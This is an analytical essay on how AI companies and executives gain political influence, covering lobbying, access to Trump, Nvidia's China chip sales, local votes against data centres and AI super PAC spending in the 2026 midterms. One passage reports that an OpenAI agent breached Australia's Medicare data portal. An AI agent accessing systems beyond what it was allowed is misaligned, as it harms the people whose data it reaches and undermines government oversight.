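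The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. That is the worst case, since a licence requirement is not a ban. With a release every 12 months instead of every six, the newest model available to Moonshot's customers would be six months old on average instead of three, even if each new model was as good as it would otherwise have been.

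By early December Congress was considering stricter controls, and chip companies lobby heavily on the subject. The administration has relied on voluntary commitments from American developers. It could in principle use its power over the chip supply to slow them too, but the main obstacle is that President Trump has rejected a slowdown.

### How the Chinese state restrains its founders

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the co-founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai and accused the country's banks of thinking like pawnshops. Ma also controlled Ant Group, a payments and lending company that was preparing to raise about $37 billion in what would have been the largest share sale in history. Regulators summoned him on 2 November. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange halted the sale, two days before trading was due to begin.

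Ma did not appear in public again until January. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), equal to 4% of its 2019 domestic sales. In January 2023 Ant announced a reorganisation that would cut Ma's share of its votes from more than half to about 6%.

Ma's speech may not have been the only reason regulators acted against Ant. The company arranged enormous numbers of loans while putting up only a small part of the money, and regulators were already drafting tighter rules for such lenders. They might have acted eventually even if Ma had said nothing, though probably not in the week of the share sale.

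Anthropic won a court order against the US government within a month of being blacklisted, whereas Ant and Alibaba accepted their treatment by Chinese regulators and promised to comply. Special voting shares protect a founder from other shareholders but offer little protection from a state that can force the founder to give them up. No American official has comparable power to take away Zuckerberg's 61% of the votes at Meta.

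Ant is not an AI company, and its case is several years old. But Alibaba later became one of China's leading AI developers, so the state reduced a founder's power without losing the technology. The state also still wants founders' cooperation. In February 2025, President Xi Jinping met with business leaders, including Ma and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng.

### What officials and evaluators cannot see

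Even strong laws can't help a government respond to an AI incident it doesn't know about. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

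Outside evaluators can see more, but only what a company shows them, and they can't always publish it. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI models can do, received internal data from Anthropic for an assessment published on 5 November 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

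That is a respectable reason, since publishing a recipe for faster AI progress would be unlikely to make AI safer. But withholding the material also suits Anthropic commercially, and outsiders can't tell how much of it was really dangerous to publish, so they have to rely on METR's judgement. METR has shown some independence by also saying that a risk report Anthropic published in August understated the acceleration. Giving a government evaluator the full text in confidence would let a second body check the conclusion without revealing the text to competitors.

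Financial law has made AI companies disclose a good deal that AI law has not. Anthropic had to disclose its voting structure, its compute commitments and its share of AI-written code before it could sell stock to the public. In an amended filing on 10 November, it told investors that it had met its own safety threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. OpenAI is still private, so it doesn't have to publish a comparable document.

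Even full access would leave officials uncertain, because nobody can yet predict everything a model will do by examining it. When the Washington court heard Anthropic's case in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon could test Claude before using it but could not be certain what Anthropic had trained it to do, and Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude. Since neither side could fully check on the other, it is not surprising that so much of the government's case was about trust.

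### The votes on data centres

Some Americans can vote on the data centres that run AI models, though few will ever vote on a model itself. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres, and 40 reportedly went against the industry.

The main news counts agree that data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, and Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, both give this count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC for the total and Bloomberg for the single town that voted in favour. These outlets may have relied on the same list, and they published within two days of the vote, before the final counts. No national authority adds up local measures, so there is no official total to compare them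 with, but a few corrections would hardly change the overall result.

However, the total combines very different decisions. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, Granville, Piqua and several other towns banned data centres outright, while Defiance, Sunbury and others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. Some of the seven measures in Illinois were advisory questions, which are not binding. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker of such measures, also includes advisory questions, along with votes on zoning and on agreements with particular developers.

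The 40 results aren't a representative sample of American opinion either. Ohio and Illinois account for 28 of the 41 measures, and a question is most likely to reach the ballot where people are already angry about a project. Voters also weren't necessarily objecting to AI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) describes concerns about electricity costs and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also describes concerns about pollution.

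### Does local opposition slow AI or move it?

A 25-megawatt limit is enough to keep out a frontier data centre. xAI's Memphis data centre, which opened in 2024, needed roughly 150 megawatts for its first 100,000 chips. But the United States has about 36,000 municipalities and townships, and 41 measures would cover around 0.1% of them, so a developer that loses a vote in one town can usually try another.

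Suppose a company needs ten new sites, and each town it approaches has the same chance *q* of refusing. On average, it will have to approach

10 ÷ (1 − *q*) towns

A company that needs ten sites would have to approach about 11 towns if one in ten refuses, 20 if half refuse, and 100 if nine in ten refuse. It can approach many towns at once, so moderate opposition means it takes more money and effort to find sites but doesn't delay the company much. The delay becomes serious when so many towns refuse that the company runs out of good sites.

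That could happen sooner than the number of towns suggests, because few places have enough spare electricity for a large data centre, and new power lines take years to build. Ohio and Illinois each have more than 200 operating data centres, so refusals there probably matter more than refusals in places where the industry never wanted to build. Opposition can also lead to costly terms for developers, such as paying for their own power supply. A company whose project fails at a late stage may lose a year on that site, even if it has others.

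There isn't yet good evidence of how many projects the November votes stopped, delayed or moved. So far they have probably mostly moved projects, since the measures apply only to particular places and don't close existing data centres. A state government could do much more. In a Bowling Green State University poll that Trapnell cites, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. If such a ban covered the whole state, developers would turn to other states or countries, where they would need a different government's permission. If several of the states with the most available power imposed similar bans, the shortage of sites could start to slow the whole industry.

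## How do AI executives gain political influence?

An AI executive's money, knowledge or fame can change a law only through an official. Someone in government has to notice what the company offers, change their mind or plans because of it, and have the authority to act. Each route to influence fails if any of these conditions isn't met.

| Route | What the company or executive has | How it can reach a decision |
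|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Money for full-time staff and outside firms | Lobbyists follow each bill, meet the officials drafting it and suggest wording |
| Personal access | A president or minister who takes their calls | The executive argues the case to someone who can order the change |
| Official advisory posts | Standing as an expert | The adviser helps write recommendations that officials may adopt |
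| Movement of staff | Well-paid jobs, and people who know the industry | Former employees make policy, or former officials tell a company whom to approach |
| Technical expertise | Knowledge that the government lacks | Officials rely on the company's account of what is dangerous or feasible |
| Funding research and policy groups | Grants | Researchers whose views the funder likes can publish and testify full time |
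| Media ownership | Control of a platform or newspaper | The owner directs the attention of voters and politicians |

AI executives also gain political influence through election spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports more than $180 million in such spending by AI companies, executives and investors before the 2026 midterms.

### Lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

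Anthropic favours more regulation than most of its rivals, and it also spends heavily on lobbying. It nearly tripled its lobbying spending to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI spent $2.22 million, Microsoft about $5 million and Google about $6.5 million, according to Financial Times figures cited in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

Published totals for AI companies' lobbying spending don't always agree. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spent a combined $3.17 million in the second quarter, and that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia. But the Project On Government Oversight's growth figures imply that all three companies together spent about $6.1 million that quarter. That would leave about $2.9 million for Nvidia, more than Anthropic is likely to have spent. One count may include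 payments that the other leaves out.

By any count, these sums are tiny for such companies. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $7.6 million an hour. If more lobbying reliably led to better laws, the companies could afford to spend a hundred times as much. Lobbyists are probably limited more by officials' time and attention than by money.

AI companies can influence laws by lobbying, as OpenAI may have done in Europe. In 2022, it sent European Union officials a paper arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not in themselves high-risk. The high-risk label would have subjected them to the AI Act's strictest duties. The draft that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not apply the label to such systems. Microsoft and Google had argued for the same thing, so OpenAI may have changed little by itself.

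### What a donor's name is worth

It is hard to tell whether political donations buy access, because people tend to give to politicians who already agree with them and would have met them anyway. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) avoided this problem with an experiment. In the summer of 2013, the liberal campaign group CREDO Action asked 191 congressional offices, all of one party, to meet some of its local members about a bill to ban a chemical. Everyone due to attend had donated to political campaigns.

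The researchers described the visitors as "local campaign donors" in emails to 64 randomly chosen offices and as "local constituents" in emails to the other 127. The emails were otherwise the same, and none said that the donors had given to the politician whose office received it.

| Most senior person the office offered | Visitors described as donors | Visitors described as constituents |
|---|---|---|
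| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 12.5% (8 offices) | 2.4% (3 offices) |
| Any senior official | 18.8% (12 offices) | 5.5% (7 offices) |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% (33 offices) | 56.7% (72 offices) |

Donors were no more likely to get a meeting, but they were over three times as likely to meet somebody senior. Chance would produce a gap this large in senior access less than 1% of the time. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, since only 11 offices offered a meeting with a member of Congress or a chief of staff.

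Gaining access to legislators does not necessarily change their votes. Only nine legislators signed up to the bill during the study, the same share in each group, and Congress never voted on it. Kalla and Broockman say their results provide little evidence about how contributions affect legislation. Suppose one in 20 meetings at the highest level changes a legislator's vote. Describing the visitors as donors raised the chance of such a meeting by about 10 percentage points, so it would change 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of votes, or one in 200.

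Donors may not get better treatment everywhere. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public-records requests to municipalities in five states and found no evidence that donors had an advantage (*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*). However, town clerks are legally required to answer such requests, while a congressional office can refuse a meeting for any reason.

The head of a frontier AI company can meet almost any politician without being known as a donor, but it is unclear what these meetings achieve.

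### Advisers, former colleagues and experts

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official body that included other technology executives. In March 2020 the commission recommended that the government pay for a national AI research infrastructure. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, sees this as steering public money towards research that suits the industry. Congress ordered a task force on the idea within a year, and a pilot scheme opened in 2024. University researchers who were short of compute had also wanted this infrastructure, so companies were not its only supporters.

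Executives can lose advisory posts quickly. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security put Altman, Amodei, Huang, Nadella and Pichai on a 22-member AI safety board. The Trump administration dismissed the members in January 2025. By September 2026 Trump was planning his own ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

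People also move between AI companies and the government. Michael Kratsios worked on technology policy in the first Trump administration, then joined the data company Scale AI. He returned to government in 2025 to run the White House science office, which helped write the administration's AI plan. Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra, who had been a technology and security official in the Biden White House, to lead its national security policy.

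In a 2012 paper, the economists Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists' knowledge of policy had not changed, so clients had evidently been paying for their connection to the senator as well as their expertise.

AI executives can use their expertise to put an idea on the political agenda, but that may not be enough to get it into law. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Gary Marcus, a critic of OpenAI who testified beside him, also called for a new agency. That September two senators who had been at the hearing, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a plan for legislation that included licensing, but Congress did not pass it.

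Donors can pay for expertise outside the AI companies. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave $55 million to start a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Helen Toner, one of the centre's directors, testified to the Senate about AI in 2024. A funder can choose people whose judgement it already trusts, so it doesn't need to give them instructions, and nothing suggests that anyone told Toner what to say. In 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia also backed outside expertise, through a programme that placed AI specialists in Senate offices.

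Officials have a good reason to listen to AI executives. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI, but few members employ anyone who has trained a model. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study of foreign lobbying, argues that legislators need policy information as well as electoral support, and give access to people who can supply either. Congress would probably write worse laws if it refused to speak to AI companies.

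Many of the people who know most about frontier models own shares in the companies that make them. An official who can't check their advice can't tell how much of it is self-interested, and this applies to Anthropic's warnings as much as to Meta's reassurances. Hearing from rival companies helps when their interests conflict, but it does little when they all want the same thing, so a government needs its own experts.

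### Owning the platform

Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in 2022 and renamed it X. On 18 December 2024 he posted more than a hundred times against a bill to keep the US government funded. Trump publicly opposed it too, and Republican leaders dropped it. The bill would have restricted American investment in Chinese AI and chips, but the shorter version that Congress passed left those restrictions out.

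Some Democrats accused Musk of trying to protect his business in China, but his posts mostly attacked the bill's length and cost. Many Republicans already disliked the bill, and Musk was then one of Trump's closest advisers as well as the owner of X. That makes it hard to tell how much X itself contributed. Congress passed similar investment restrictions a year later, so the effect on AI policy was probably a delay.

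### Jensen Huang and chips for China

At a White House lunch on 29 September 2026, Huang sat on Trump's right and Musk on his left (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). Amodei was also at the table. They signed a one-page accord that day, which Amodei told reporters was only "a start" (Basu). Huang, who thought new laws were unnecessary, got much more of what he wanted than Amodei did. But Trump had opposed AI regulation for some time, so the seating and the accord may reflect his existing agreement with Huang rather than Huang's influence.

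Huang's campaign to sell AI chips in China is better evidence because it lasted long enough to compare what he asked for with what he got.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Huang attends a dinner at Trump's Florida club. Days later, the administration halts sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy earlier rules |
| July 2025 | Huang meets Trump at the White House, and the administration reverses the H20 decision |
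| August 2025 | Nvidia and its rival AMD agree to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales |
| December 2025 | Huang meets Trump again. Trump says that Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government |
| Early 2026 | The Commerce Department revises its export policy for chips |
| Mid-November 2026 | Huang resigns, and his temporary replacement says that Nvidia has stopped shipping these chips to China |
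| 23 November 2026 | Nvidia's board reinstates Huang |
| 1 December 2026 | Huang testifies to two House committees |

Huang described the bargaining over the H200 under oath. Trump first asked for 50% of the proceeds, Huang suggested 15%, and Trump settled on 25%, as Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). On that quarter's sales, the difference between 50% and 25% was worth $600 million, or about 16 times what Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic together had spent on federal lobbying since the start of 2024. (At 50%, Nvidia might have sold fewer chips, or none.)

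*Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang named Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as his main contacts in the administration, but could not recall whether he had deleted text messages with them. Before the testimony, White House lawyers had emailed Huang's team, urging him to be careful about what he disclosed.

Huang says that export restrictions help the Chinese chip maker Huawei by giving it a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). This argument may have persuaded Trump, but there are several other explanations for his decisions. Lutnick linked the H20 reversal in July 2025 to a trade deal over Chinese magnets, which American manufacturers needed. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, already wanted the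 world to depend on American chips. Trump may also have liked the government's share of the revenue, regardless of who proposed the sales.

Access alone clearly wasn't enough. The April 2025 dinner did not prevent the H20 ban, and the sale of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips was still hypothetical by December 2026. Approval did not guarantee customers either, because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. Huang probably made the H200 decision more likely and got Nvidia a better price. The evidence that he caused the H20 reversal is weaker, since the trade talks alone could explain it.

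Amodei opposes selling powerful chips to China, but Anthropic's growing lobbying budget did not stop the H200 sales. By 19 November, when a House committee published the records, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200 chips.

Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) attributes Huang's departure in November partly to a relationship with the head of a company under investigation over chip smuggling. Within days, the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that Nvidia had stopped selling H200 chips to China. The government had issued a new chip rule the day before her announcement, so the timing doesn't show how much Huang's departure contributed to the halt.

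In its November forecast, Nvidia assumed no more licensed sales of these chips to China, even though the US approvals were still in place. Huang has been back since 23 November and still defends the sales, while Congress is considering tighter controls. If Nvidia resumes shipments under the same rules, that would be better evidence that the policy depends on him.

Huang's return also shows how much he depends on Trump. *'I can't wait to get back to work'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the board was confident he posed no security risk because of what the US government had told it, and Mollman writes that Trump helped engineer the reinstatement. Trump has also talked about the government taking a stake in Nvidia. Huang testified, "Whenever he calls I'm at his service." An executive with that much to lose may have influence only while he asks for things the president is willing to give.

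### Influence through ideas

Executives may also influence officials and voters by changing how they think about AI. For example, someone who believes nobody can stop a technology won't try hard to slow it down.

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) looked for excessive trust in technology among an "AI executive elite" of 19 chief executives, technology chiefs and investors. Pérez-Urbina analysed 14 essays, articles and book chapters from 2017 to 2025, two each by seven members of the group, and labelled sentences that expressed this trust, for example by promising a near-perfect future, and sentences that contradicted it. Each text's score was the weighted number of sentences expressing excessive trust minus the weighted number contradicting it, adjusted for the text's length.

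Marc Andreessen's essays and one of Altman's scored among the most enthusiastic, while a 2023 text by Amodei scored strongly in the opposite direction. Ten of the 14 texts combined a promise of a far better future with the idea that technology drives progress. In 13 of the 14, the author acknowledged a risk and then tried to manage, justify or resolve it in a way that favoured technology, often by proposing more technology.

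Five of the seven authors became more enthusiastic between their two texts. That is weak evidence of a trend, because if each author were equally likely to become more or less enthusiastic, at least five of the seven would become more enthusiastic 23% of the time. An author can also write differently for a different audience without changing his mind. The selection favoured people who write a lot, so Huang and Musk are absent despite their obvious influence. Pérez-Urbina makes no claim about how the texts affected readers.

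Leach studied 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 and found that industry witnesses and senators agreed that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies had to lead it to protect the country's values and interests. Leach argues that these beliefs made strict regulation seem futile or even un-American.

Senators and executives talked alike at the hearings, but that doesn't show that the senators learned it from the executives. One of Leach's examples is the claim that the AI genie is out of the bottle, a very old cliché that both Senator Cory Booker and Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, used. Booker said it at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from Dally's testimony.

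The witness list is also mixed evidence of industry dominance. Leach counts 21 witnesses in one place and 16 in another, so the ten from industry made up either a little under half or a little under two-thirds of the total. Marcus and Yoshua Bengio are each labeled as both academic and industry, although both are prominent critics of the companies. Altman, the most famous witness, asked for licensing, which would have been stricter than the system Congress left in place.

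Researchers would get better evidence by following the same officials over time, or by randomly varying which arguments officials hear and recording what they do. Text analysis can identify which ideas are worth testing this way.

### Power without lobbying

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom described how companies can influence government without meeting officials. Governments depend on companies for jobs, investment and tax revenue, but in a market economy they can't order companies to invest. Officials know that voters will blame them if investment goes elsewhere, so they avoid policies that might drive it away, even if no executive has complained. Political scientists call this the structural power of business.

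Officials' beliefs about whether a company will move its investment matter more than the company's intentions. Suppose a governor thinks a new safety law has a 10% chance of sending a $10 billion data centre to another state. The expected loss is $1 billion of investment, which may be enough to stop the law even if the company never considered leaving.

States competing for data centres may offer tax breaks without being asked, because officials fear losing the investment. Virginia exempts data-centre companies from sales tax on their equipment, which cost the state more than $900 million in revenue in fiscal 2023. The legislature's research staff estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment receiving the tax break would not have come without it, so the fear was probably justified. Data-centre companies also lobby for these tax breaks, so it is hard to tell how much officials would have offered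 unasked.

Executives sometimes openly threaten to leave a market because of regulation. In May 2023, Altman said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later, after European officials had publicly criticised the remark, he said the company had no plans to leave. Open threats may therefore be less effective than implied ones.

Structural power also has limits. Local voters rejected data centres in 40 of the 41 ballot votes in November 2026, despite the investment the centres would have brought. A data centre employs few people once it is running, and residents may care more about their electricity bills. A company also can't easily move a data centre after building it, so a government has more room to regulate existing sites than it does when trying to attract new ones.

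Lindblom's idea is difficult to test, because officials who favour business for fear of losing investment leave no lobbying record, and critics can read almost any decision that favours business as proof. Comparing similar states would help. If states that depend more on AI investment consistently pass weaker laws, even with equal lobbying, structural power would be a likely cause.

A company's investment plans can influence politicians in ways the company doesn't want. Anthropic, for example, campaigns for stricter AI rules but also plans to set up its own data centres. A governor afraid of losing one of these data centres might weaken a safety law that Anthropic supports.

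## Does AI money in politics change elections and laws?

On the morning of the US midterm elections, 3 November 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) called them the first test of voter sentiment on the AI race. By then AI executives and investors had spent tens of millions of dollars on candidates for Congress. That money can change a law only if it changes who wins or how the winners behave, and if enough of those winners then pass or block a bill.

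### Two rival networks

Most of the money passed through two networks of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. Public First launched a few months later to counter it and wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). In July, Stan described the spending on Leading the Future's side as an attempt to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them (2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*).

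| Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Dario Amodei | Public First | $1 million |
| Anthropic | A nonprofit associated with Public First | Millions of dollars, not for use on elections |

Andreessen and Horowitz founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. Some reports credit the firm with a $50 million gift, probably the same money as the founders' two gifts. If that money is counted once, three households gave Leading the Future $75 million. The network reportedly started with about $100 million, some of which was probably only promised, so these households supplied at least three-quarters of it.

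Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told OpenAI's staff in June that he had no plans to give the second half, and that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the group had become. Employees had criticised the first gift as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block regulation. In July, some of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. The Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for Brockman's change of mind. It has an interest in claiming this, but Brockman's own message also mentioned the effect on staff. If the employees did change his mind, they kept $25 million out of the campaign, more than Public First spent on any single candidate.

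Anthropic gave money on the condthat the recipient not spend it on elections, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Such a gift may still increase the recipient's election spending by freeing up its other money. Suppose a group has $20 million and plans to spend half on advertisements about bills and half on candidates. If a restricted gift of $10 million pays for the advertisements about bills, the group can spend its own $20 million on candidates, doubling its election spending without breaking the condition. Nobody has shown that this happened at Public First, but the condition alone doesn't rule it out.

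### How much the AI groups spent

Published figures for the same election run from about $10 million to $250 million because they count different things.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $250 million | Spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together |
| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors, by late September |
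| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs alone on 68 House and Senate seats |
| $50.7 million | Spending by Leading the Future and Public First in the primaries only |
| About $10 million | Spending by Leading the Future in the general election only |

The first total comes from Molly White, a writer who tracks technology companies' political spending. White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, attributes $170 million of the $250 million to the cryptocurrency industry. That leaves about $80 million for AI, which matches the $79 million in the table. Both figures come from White's tracker, so the match is more a check on the arithmetic than independent confirmation.

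The $180 million figure from Campaign Legal Center is what donors gave, while the $79 million is what groups spent on particular seats. Groups also spend on staff and general advertising, and they don't spend everything they raise. Leading the Future, for example, finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

Spending totals also depend on when they were counted. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) puts the network's general-election spending at $7.4 million as of 26 October, about a week before the vote. It also reports that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges breaks disclosure rules.

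The AI groups spent $79 million, about 2% of the $3.69 billion in outside spending that Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* counts across the 474 House and Senate races. Anthropic takes in about that much revenue in ten hours at its third-quarter rate. The money could still matter a great deal in a single race, and the two networks put more than a quarter of it into one primary.

### New York's 12th District

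Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan where the Democratic nominee almost always wins. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and supporters of AI regulation spent far more to help him. Stan puts Public First's share at about $15 million, while Fortune (2026) counts $19 million from all the pro-safety groups. Sledge's combined total of $21.3 million for Leading the Future and Public First implies that Public First spent about $13 million. These estimates probably differ because of late filings and because they include different groups.

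Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. Leading the Future kept its main target out of Congress, but Lasher's position on AI is much the same. He co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supports a pause in building data centres, and promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. Public First's backers did not get the result they wanted either. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune that they had wanted to say "they elected a vocal AI regulation champion".

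Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, thinks the attack backfired. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes him arguing that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future joined the race, and that the backlash lifted him to within a few thousand votes of winning. Bores similarly told Sledge that the spending had helped to elevate AI as an issue. But voters were seeing both the attacks on Bores and an even more expensive campaign in his favour during the same months, so his rise could have come from either, or from ordinary campaigning.

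Leading the Future's behaviour afterwards is better evidence of whether its $8 million worked. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would go on backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". An unnamed person familiar with the network's strategy thought it unlikely to attack another candidate on this scale, according to a news report on Encode AI's website. A group that believed its spending had worked would probably have celebrated the result and planned to do it again.

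### The close races in November

Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive general-election race was in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs backed the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million, including the primary runoff.

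By the next morning, news organisations had called 12 competitive races in which cryptocurrency or AI groups had spent money, and the side those groups backed had lost nine. White counts $74.7 million spent on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But the cryptocurrency industry spent more than $64 million of the losing total trying to keep the Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. In the other 11 races, the groups' side lost eight, but the groups spent about $28 million on winning campaigns and $11 million on losing ones.

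AI groups played a small part in these defeats. The AI money that White lists in the nine lost races adds up to about $7.1 million, or 9% of the $79 million. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. White's tracker shows that AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent $112 million in the general election, $92.4 million of it on competitive races. These figures are compatible because cryptocurrency groups made most of the large expenditures.

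"AI money" also includes spending by groups with opposing goals, so when they take opposite sides in a race, some AI donors get the result they wanted whoever wins. In Colorado, Public First spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman, Gabe Evans, who lost his seat. In North Carolina, Leading the Future helped the Republican Laurie Buckhout in her primary. The Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her, and she lost.

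*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that voters' opposition to data centres influenced important races as Democrats won control of Congress. That is plausible, given the local votes against data centres on the same day. But *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) reports that other billionaires' candidates also lost that night, including Elon Musk's choice in Texas. The Republican billionaire Vivek Ramaswamy spent millions on his own race for governor of Ohio and lost. AI groups backed Republicans in many of the closest races, and Republicans generally did badly that night. A fair test would compare AI-backed Republicans with similar Republicans in similar seats who got no AI money.

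### Why win rates mislead

A spokesman for Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency network, told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White, who counts 92 races, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 in which they were the favourites and 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

The overall rate depends heavily on how many favourites a group supports:

overall win rate = (share of favourites × favourites' win rate) + (share of close races × win rate in close races)

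A group that backs candidates who are sure to win in 80% of its races, and picks by coin toss in the rest, can expect its candidates to win 90% of the time (0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50%) without influencing any of the results.

A loss can hide the effect of money. Suppose a candidate would have got 47% of the vote, and $5 million of advertising raises that to 49%. The money moved 2% of the voters, but the candidate still lost. Another candidate, who was going to get 65% anyway, receives $150,000 and wins. Donors put most of their money into races where the result is in doubt, so they often spend the most on the races they are most likely to lose.

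In 1994 the economist Steven Levitt got around part of this problem by studying House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, which removes most of the differences in the candidates' talent and reputation. He found that an extra $100,000 in spending, in 1990 dollars, gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote. In 2018 Kalla and Broockman pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom people chose in general elections. They did find effects in some primaries, where voters can't use party loyalty to choose between candidates.

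If that is right, the AI networks were sensible to spend most of their money in primaries. Graham's defeat in South Carolina would then be weak evidence that voters punished her for her donors, since the advertising may have changed very few votes in either direction.

Spending on safe seats can still make sense, because a member of Congress who was certain to win may be grateful for the help anyway and will vote on AI laws for years. White describes this as buying or rewarding loyalty. Any effect would show up in how members vote and whom they agree to meet, rather than in election results.

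### The threat of spending

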